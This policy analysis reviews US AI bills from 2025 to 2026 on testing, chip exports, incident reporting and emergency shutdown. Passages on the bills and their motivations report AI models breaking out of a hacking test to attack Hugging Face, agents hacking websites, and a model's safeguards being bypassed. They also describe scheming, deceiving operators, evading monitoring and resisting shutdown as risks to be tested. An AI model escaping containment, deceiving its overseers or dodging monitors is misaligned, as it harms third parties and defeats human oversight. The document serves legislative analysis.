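The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the committee to write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, and for reducing their risks. The committee must also forecast how AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and study what adversaries might do with it.

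One of the committee's tasks is to assess how humans could override AI through technical or other controls. This is close to the problem of loss of control, but it concerns commanders who use AI in military operations, not whether a company can control a model it is still developing.

Section 1535 binds only the Defense Department, so no company has to attend a meeting, answer questions or hand over a model. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned that busy senior officials might delegate the work to subordinates who would do only enough to satisfy Congress. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might hold just three or four meetings before its report is due on January 31, 2027.

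The Secretary of Defense had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a briefing on the plans. By the end of June, the Pentagon had released nothing to show whether the committee had been established. The law requires a public, unclassified report, so outsiders should soon be able to judge the committee's work. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

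### Security rules for the AI that the Pentagon buys

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act could affect frontier developers more directly. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and then make contractors follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address insider threats, tampering, theft, and the "poisoning" of training data, in which an attacker plants data that corrupts a model's behavior.

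Congress told the department to prioritize the most capable systems, since hackers may want them most. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government computers used for work such as intelligence and military command.

The rules cover any company with a Defense Department contract to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. The definition of the technology includes model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop the system.

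The Pentagon might buy access to a chatbot that the developer also sells to the public. Even if the developer ran the military's copy on a separate, well-guarded server, a spy could still steal the same weights from the company's ordinary data centers. Rules to prevent that theft would therefore have to cover those data centers too, so the model that civilian customers use would also be protected to a military standard.

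The Pentagon's security rules for contractors would bind frontier developers indirectly. They would be the closest thing Congress has enacted to the compulsory security standards in S. 5616, but unlike those standards, they would apply only to companies that chose to sell to the Pentagon. A contractor that broke the rules could lose its contract, and one that falsely claimed to follow them could be sued for defrauding the government.

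The Pentagon could also interpret the section narrowly. Congress told it to tailor the rules to each contractor's work where practicable, which might let a company argue that only the copy of its model that the military uses needs the strictest protection. A developer that sells through a cloud company may have no contract with the department, and it is unclear whether the rules would apply to it. The rules cover only security, so nobody could use them to stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

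Congress required a progress update on the framework in June 2026 but set no deadline for finishing it. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of better security against how much it would slow AI down. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the Pentagon is to build the rules into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which already assesses how defense contractors handle sensitive data. If the Pentagon wanted strict rules, it would then have an established way to check compliance.

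Section 1533, a separate provision, requires the Pentagon to assess the AI it uses for performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A powerful model that 50 specialists use to plan cyberattacks could therefore be exempt.

### Bills on terrorism and biological weapons

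Some members introduced short bills that each addressed a single threat. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 1736, advanced furthest. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced it in February 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it 21 to 0 in September, and the House passed it by voice vote on November 19, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). The Senate sent it to its own Homeland Security Committee the next day, and it has not advanced since. A related Senate bill from June 2026 is before the same committee.

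The U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) would require the Department of Homeland Security to report each year on terrorists' use of generative AI. The text that the committee sent to the House covers two uses: spreading propaganda to recruit people, and getting better at developing or using CBRN weapons. The department would recommend countermeasures and publish the unclassified part of each report.

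The annual analysis would cover incidents from the previous calendar year. That makes sense for propaganda, which terrorists produce all the time, but it is a poor way to watch for a pandemic weapon, whose first successful use could be catastrophic. Testing new models' capabilities would give earlier warning, but the bill doesn't require such tests and places no requirements on AI companies.

The bills on biological risk made less progress. In July 2023 Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have had the federal health department study whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their second bill would have required a public health strategy for threats involving AI. Only the third bill, Markey's Securing Gene Synthesis Act, was aimed at binding companies, and it would have led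 to rules for those that make DNA to order, not for AI developers. None of the three got a floor vote before the 118th Congress ended.

### How the GAIN AI Act worked

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have put American buyers of advanced AI chips ahead of buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed it as an amendment to the defense bill in September 2025.

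Banks and Warren gave partly commercial reasons, printed in the Congressional Record's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025). They said that demand for the chips far exceeded supply, and that Americans were waiting months while manufacturers used scarce factory capacity to fill foreign orders. They also wanted the government to refuse export licenses for the most powerful chips.

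A chipmaker that wanted to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company would first have to announce the planned sale and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. Any American companies that asked would come first. The chipmaker would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that the sale wouldn't cause one, and that it wasn't offering foreign buyers a better deal. The Commerce Department would have to refuse a license to any chipmaker that didn't certify this.

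A company with more American orders than it could fill could not have honestly signed the certificate, so the rule would have worked much like an export ban while the shortage lasted.

In November, Banks, Warren and four other senators, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Republican Tom Cotton, filed a revised version as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025). It made several concessions to business. Chipmakers would no longer have to publish their prices, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers would be exempt. American companies that met certain security and ownership standards could also ship chips to their own facilities in most countries without the usual licenses, which would have helped large cloud companies with data centers abroad.

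### Who fought over it

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips sold around the world and had recently made deals to allow some sales to China. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, still included the measure in a package of amendments to the defense bill. The Senate passed the bill 77 to 20 on October 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). The vote was on the whole defense bill, so it doesn't show how many senators supported GAIN.

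Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic backed the measure, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). All three supporters needed large numbers of chips, so their commercial interests aligned with the security argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

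Nvidia argued that the rule was unnecessary, because the company would never deprive American customers of chips, and that the rule would restrict competition abroad. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that it would speed up China's AI efforts and make it harder for American chipmakers to get a fair price. Nvidia's argument about supply has a weakness, because if its American customers were already getting all the chips they wanted, the company could easily have signed the certificate.

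Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported on November 20 that White House officials were again pressing members to reject the measure, even though its "America first" framing was meant to appeal to the administration. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped the senators' meeting and told reporters that Huang was not an objective source on sales to China (Brown, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, 2025).

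The House had never put GAIN in its version of the defense bill, and negotiators left it out of the final text, which they released a few days after Huang's visit. They also left out a proposal to preempt state AI laws. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called GAIN's exclusion a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. But the White House had opposed GAIN since September, so Huang's visit probably wasn't decisive.

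### The limits of the argument about China

Other measures against China survived the same negotiations. The final act bans the Defense Department from using DeepSeek's models and restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, including AI. The investment limits are more comparable to GAIN because they constrain American businesses. Nextgov/FCW reported that an earlier version of the limits, like GAIN, was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. GAIN's absence from the House bill therefore can't fully explain why it failed.

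Opposition to GAIN is a more likely explanation. The DeepSeek ban cost American AI companies nothing and removed a competitor. The Treasury Department already restricted some investments in China under a 2023 order by President Biden, so investors had time to adjust. GAIN threatened future sales by the world's most valuable company, and the White House lobbied against it.

The argument about China also didn't settle the question, because a member of Congress who wanted above all to beat China could have voted either way. Banks said the United States should keep scarce chips away from a rival, while Sacks and Nvidia said it should sell chips abroad to keep American technology in the lead.

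On December 8, the day the Armed Services committees formally released the final text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's rule for those sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect in January and contains some conditions similar to GAIN's.

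| | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 version | Commerce rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American customers | Get 15 business days to ask for the chips first | Must not face delays because of the exports |
| Factory capacity | Exports must not foreseeably reduce critical capacity for American buyers | Exports must not divert capacity from American buyers |
| Limit on exports | No fixed limit | Half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers |
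| Independent testing of the chips | Not required | Required before export |

Banks later claimed that the rule had adopted GAIN's "core principles" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). That is fair about the supply conditions, but the rule also made it possible to sell chips for which the department had previously presumed it would deny licenses. In September, Banks and Warren had urged the department to deny licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or more on the government's measure of processing performance. The January rule allows case-by-case approval for chips scoring up to 21,000.

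The Commerce Department can also relax the conditions without asking Congress. Banks has since tried to write them into law through the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027.

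## The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and the push against new AI rules, 2025 to 2026

The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act and also resisted new federal or state rules for AI developers. It accepted that advanced models could pose security risks and kept a federal office to test for them with companies that volunteered. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed making such tests compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is the bill most similar to S. 5616. Both would bind developers and could stop a release, but S. 2938 covers loss of control in addition to weapons and cyber threats, the only risks S. 5616 covered.

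### Testing without new rules

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In it, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship. Yet the office's new mission was largely about security. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and resist burdensome rules abroad.

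A tester can show that a model is good at hacking by asking it to break into a practice network. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate before it happens, and Lutnick's list did not include it.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, warns in its section on evaluating frontier models that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Bullock (2025) welcomed this passage in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The plan assigns CAISI to evaluate those risks together with developers. Its biosecurity section would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, but the plan places no comparable requirement on AI developers.

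Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove it from the bill, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

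The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. A compromise between Cruz and Blackburn had collapsed hours earlier, and once the moratorium was sure to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote was about whether states could regulate AI, so it doesn't show how many senators wanted federal rules.

Cruz was still interested in a moratorium in October 2025 but had not said whether it would go into a must-pass bill, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). With President Trump's support, House leaders then tried to put preemption into the defense act, but negotiators left it out.

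On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, Trump also asked advisers to draft a national standard for Congress to pass. The administration needed votes to pass it, which gave leverage to members who wanted federal duties on developers.

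### What the bill would require

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on September 29, between the two fights over state laws. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to start an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which would offer classified tests. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

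The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect, as in S. 5616.

Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over any materials the department needed to run it. These could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of how the company trained it. No one could release a covered model, even as open weights, or sell access to it without meeting both requirements.

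The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A company that refused to take part and kept its model on the market for a year would owe at least $365 million. The same minimum would apply to a university group that substantially modified a large open model and posted the result. By contrast, the office in S. 5616 could have set a small fine.

The program would test models for their likelihood of causing an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes:

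- loss of control
- weaponization by foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations or other adversaries of the US government
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets

It also covers attempts at any of these.

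Some of the bill's definitions are loose. A system that "deviates from rules established by human designers" meets its definition of loss of control even if operators can correct the system immediately. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French. The program's figures on loss of control would be of little use unless it separated such trivial failures from dangerous ones.

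The weaponization item has the opposite problem. The bill doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, and its list of attackers fits governments and organized groups better than a lone person trying to start a pandemic, which was Jeff Alstott's main worry in 2023. Officials could probably count such a person as "another adversary", but the sponsors could have made this much clearer.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing rules, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. It would also address whether oversight needed a new agency or more money. Because the program could take 90 days to start, the department might have only 270 days to test models and write the first plan. The department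 would then update the plan every year until the program ended after seven years.

### How the bill differs from S. 5616

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the review | A new Commerce Department office | An Energy Department program |
| Developer's duty before release | Run the government's test and notify the office | Join the program and hand over requested materials |
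| Reason to stop a release | The model poses too great a CBRN or cyber risk | The developer has not taken part |
| Time limit on the government | 90 days per review | None |
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Prison | Up to ten years for knowingly releasing a banned model | None |
| Money authorized | $50 million | None |

The third row is the most important. S. 2938 does not require a model to pass its tests. If the testers found that a model gave expert help with a nerve agent, they would report it to the company and recommend precautions, but a company that had met its duties could still release the model. The Commerce office in S. 5616 could have banned such a model.

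The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's mandatory tests would also cover loss of control, by checking whether a model lies to its operators or resists being shut down. S. 5616 left this out of its tests. But the Energy Department could only report the results to Congress, and couldn't block a release on these grounds either. The bill leaves it to a later Congress to decide what should happen when a model fails.

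The reasons given for the two bills also differ. Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and labor protections, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, while Blumenthal accused companies of rushing out unsafe products. S. 2938 was therefore framed only partly around national security. It also went well beyond the senators' 2023 outline, which had not mentioned superintelligence.

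### The objections and how well they hold up

Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quoted his remark and described the bill as requiring developers to submit models for "testing and approval". That description is wrong because the bill contains no approval step.

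Ball's worry is still reasonable, because the bill does not define "participate". An Energy Secretary who disliked a company could keep asking for more documents, and the company couldn't release its model until it had supplied them. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and no procedure for appeals. A limit like the 90 days in S. 5616 would address much of this worry.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledged that the department would get no regulatory powers over developers, but called compulsory disclosure backed by fines "a de facto regulatory scheme". The blog predicted that the scheme would grow into active regulation. The sponsors could hardly deny this, since they had asked for a plan for permanent oversight, but it is an objection only for those who oppose such oversight.

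*Reason* also argued that compliance would use up time and money that American companies need to stay ahead. The cost would depend mostly on how long companies had to wait. Handing over existing files is cheap for a company that spends billions on training, but waiting several months for a test would be expensive.

If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, one clause would have officials propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". *Reason* found this ominous. The clause doesn't give anyone the power to take over a company, but it was easy to attack in a Republican Congress. Negotiators dropped even H.R. 3919's milder provision for a study of a government AI project.

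The most serious criticism of the testing program came in April 2026, after Senator Blackburn had copied it into a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would also create one national set of rules for AI. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the proposal as a way to write Trump's December order into law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the testing program on four grounds.

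The think tank's first concern was theft. If the Energy Department held copies of every leading model's weights, spies would have another place to steal them from. The department has a poor security record, with 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

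The bill lets the department request model weights but doesn't require it to, so its testers could work on the company's own servers without taking copies. But the bill doesn't limit them to that, and it sets no security standard for what the department collects. That is a bad omission in a bill partly about foreign adversaries, and it would be easy to fix.

The think tank also argued that the program would duplicate CAISI, which already has relationships with the companies and works with the national laboratories. That is partly true, but CAISI tests with unclassified information. Someone has to check whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, and the Energy Department's experts are the obvious choice. Congress could have CAISI lead the work and bring in the laboratories for classified tests.

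The Foundation for American Innovation defended voluntary testing as "a healthy equilibrium" that Congress should strengthen. It also objected that the bill's testing program came with no funding. This is a weakness, since a short-staffed program with no deadlines could delay releases. The case for voluntary testing is harder to judge, because it works well while companies cooperate, but a company with a worrying model has the most reason to stop cooperating.

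MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill but argued that it should go further. It noted that developers would not have to disclose anything before starting to train a model or using it internally. The bill counts a company that takes steps to begin a large training run as a covered developer, so the department might be able to request information at that stage, but it would first have to find out about the run, which no one would have to report. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to address superintelligence built in other countries.

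The bill defines an adverse AI incident at length but does not require companies to report one after release, a simpler gap that the sponsors could close with one sentence.

### From referral to the demand for a vote

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. By June 2026 that was still its only formal step, and it had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn, according to LegisLetter. Of the bill's three backers, only Blackburn sat on the committee. Cruz, the committee's chair, had introduced the SANDBOX Act that same September to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) described it as the first proposal in a larger plan. Cruz was working to loosen regulation, so he had no obvious reason to schedule a markup of S. 2938.

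In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, under which the Energy Department would test advanced models only for nuclear risks. Like the program in S. 2938, this one would last seven years and require annual reports. It would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years and protect their trade secrets, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

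The ATOMIC Act is framed around security, but it keeps some of the Senate bill's concern with loss of control. Its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes scheming that involves nuclear weapons or facilities, according to Deseret News (2026). Maloy's military aide told the newspaper that testing was "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The bill was introduced too late in the Congress to tell whether the narrower argument could attract more support.

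The Senate bill got new attention that September. AI agents had hacked public websites and outside companies, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Hawley was also investigating OpenAI's role in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that an OpenAI test set off the attack.

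Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They argued that the hacking had removed "lingering doubts" that AI agents could damage the country's computer systems (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, September 15, 2026). In 2025 they had talked about jobs and civil liberties alongside national security when promoting the same bill, but now they led with cyberattacks. The incidents also made it harder to separate security concerns from concerns about loss of control, since a model that hacks a website without its developer's permission raises both.

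The new emphasis did not persuade Republican leaders. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI proposal ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Majority Leader John Thune preferred a bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, which Cruz was also working on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

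Hawley made a more modest case to reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it" so that it continued. This described the tests fairly, but not the fines or the ban on release.

On September 16, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that Congress had almost no time left to act before the midterm elections. Two weeks later, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. Blumenthal urged colleagues to support S. 2938, while Hawley promoted a planned bill to make companies liable for reckless AI design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, two other Republicans on the panel, stressed the need to keep up with China.

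The hearing covered the attacks in general and took place outside the committee that controls the bill, so the status of S. 2938 is still "introduced only". No vote appears to have followed the senators' letter.

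## House bills on catastrophic risk and emergency shutdown, 2026

By the time Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote in September 2026, several House members had written their own bills on frontier models. AI had become much better at hacking that year. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that those abilities had moved her to support a federal bill. In July, OpenAI models, including one that had not yet been released, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, later complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

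Mythos mainly raised the fear that people would misuse a model, while the Hugging Face attack was closer to loss of control. The main House bills of 2026 try to deal with both risks.

### The June export controls

Members had also recently seen the government stop a model without a law designed for that purpose. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

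Bullock argued that the way officials made the decision was a serious problem, even if the decision was right. They seemed to have been caught by surprise, relied on powers that Congress never designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. This is a good argument for legislation because it should appeal both to people worried about dangerous models and to people worried about arbitrary officials.

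### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the 2024 House bill on an AI testing center, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Trahan agreed in exchange for federal duties on developers. On June 4 they published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered schools, labor statistics and computing for researchers. On July 23 they introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

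| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 269 pages | 74 pages |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who runs the oversight | CAISI, moved out of NIST | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
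| State laws preempted | Those "specifically regulating" AI development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers have more duties than other companies, and "very large" ones have the most. A company is very large if it has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years.

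A company must meet both financial tests to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no product to sell would therefore be exempt from the extra duties, even though its models might be as dangerous as a large company's.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models that became dangerous.

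### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
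- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first item is the concern behind S. 5616, and the other two cover AI systems acting on their own, so the FRONTIER Act is a mixed bill, like S. 2938. Trahan presented the June draft as a response to threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

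The damage has to come from one incident, so a model that helped criminals steal $2 million from each of a thousand small businesses might not qualify, even though the total would be $2 billion. The bill does close one likely loophole, because information doesn't count as publicly available just because another company's general-purpose model also provides it. A developer couldn't excuse its chatbot's advice on nerve agents by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

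### Safety frameworks and two kinds of audit

Every large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the developer would explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, how it guards the model's weights, and how it responds to incidents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.

California already requires frameworks, but Bullock noted that xAI complies with a bare-bones one, which describes its practices in general terms. Federal minimum standards could force companies to be more specific.

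An outside auditor would check once a year whether each large developer had followed its own framework. That doesn't help much if the framework is weak, so very large developers would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough and report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

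The developer pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Bullock warned that, without close government supervision, auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The bill's main safeguard is the department's power to revoke a verifier's license, for example if the verifier approved a model whose precautions proved inadequate. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be careful.

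Precautions count as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would be very hard to apply. A company could claim that its model would help cure cancer, and the verifier would have to weigh that against a small chance of a pandemic. A verifier who took the claim seriously could justify a great deal of risk.

The July bill also leaves unclear what happens after a bad report. The company would have two weeks to describe what it had done or planned to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Bullock had criticized the June draft because a developer might not have to do anything meaningful in response to an auditor's advice. The July bill lets the department write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it doesn't plainly require a company to fix the problem.

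Bullock had also wanted stronger protection for employees who report serious dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The July bill has no whistleblower section, and it leaves out the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorized for CAISI.

### Reporting incidents

Developers of every size would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

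*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident don't require harm. These are unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, even if the damage was far below $1 billion.

Every three months, large developers would also send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. S. 5616 had no such requirement. The department would learn about a powerful model before its release, although the summary would be the company's own account of the risks.

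A developer that violated these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue.

### Emergency orders from the Commerce Department

A company wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

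If this law had existed in June, when the department restricted Fable 5, the Secretary could have issued a provisional order immediately after either giving Anthropic a chance to fix the problem or explaining in writing why there was no time. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, and the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide and would have borne the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order would have lasted at most 45 days. A final order would have required a written finding and lasted 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

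The bill would have given Anthropic a clear procedure, but not necessarily a quicker result. No court could have reviewed the merits of the provisional order during the 45 days, whereas the actual controls lasted less than three weeks. The Secretary might also have failed to show that a bypassed safeguard could lead to a billion dollars in damage.

Under the bill, the government could restrict models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. This would limit the President as well as the agencies. The White House may not want that limit, since Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call. An administration could also try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as keeping technology away from China, and using export controls again.

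### The fight over state laws

The June draft's preemption of state laws drew the most opposition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' existing minimum protections into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would be harmful overall.

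The July version would preempt state law more narrowly. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the preemption is aimed at laws closely related to the bill, such as the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate people and businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the draft but called the new bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

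Two problems remained. The sponsors had dropped the three-year limit on the ban, so Congress would have to act again to restore the states' powers. Roll Call was still reporting the limit in September. The ban also covers AI models of any size, while most of the federal duties apply only to frontier models. A state therefore couldn't require disclosure about the catastrophic risks of a small biological model, even though no federal rule would cover it.

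When the bill was introduced, Trahan said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard", according to Jay Obernolte's office. On November 19 she proposed a revision that would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and would add an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. If these orders let officials require repairs before a danger became imminent, they could fill the gap after a bad verification report.

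The revision would address the main complaint from safety groups, but it would remove what Obernolte had wanted most from the original bargain. That may make Republican votes harder to get.

### The Lieu-Moran "kill switch" bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a simpler bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the most powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch", a way for the company to shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and a company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

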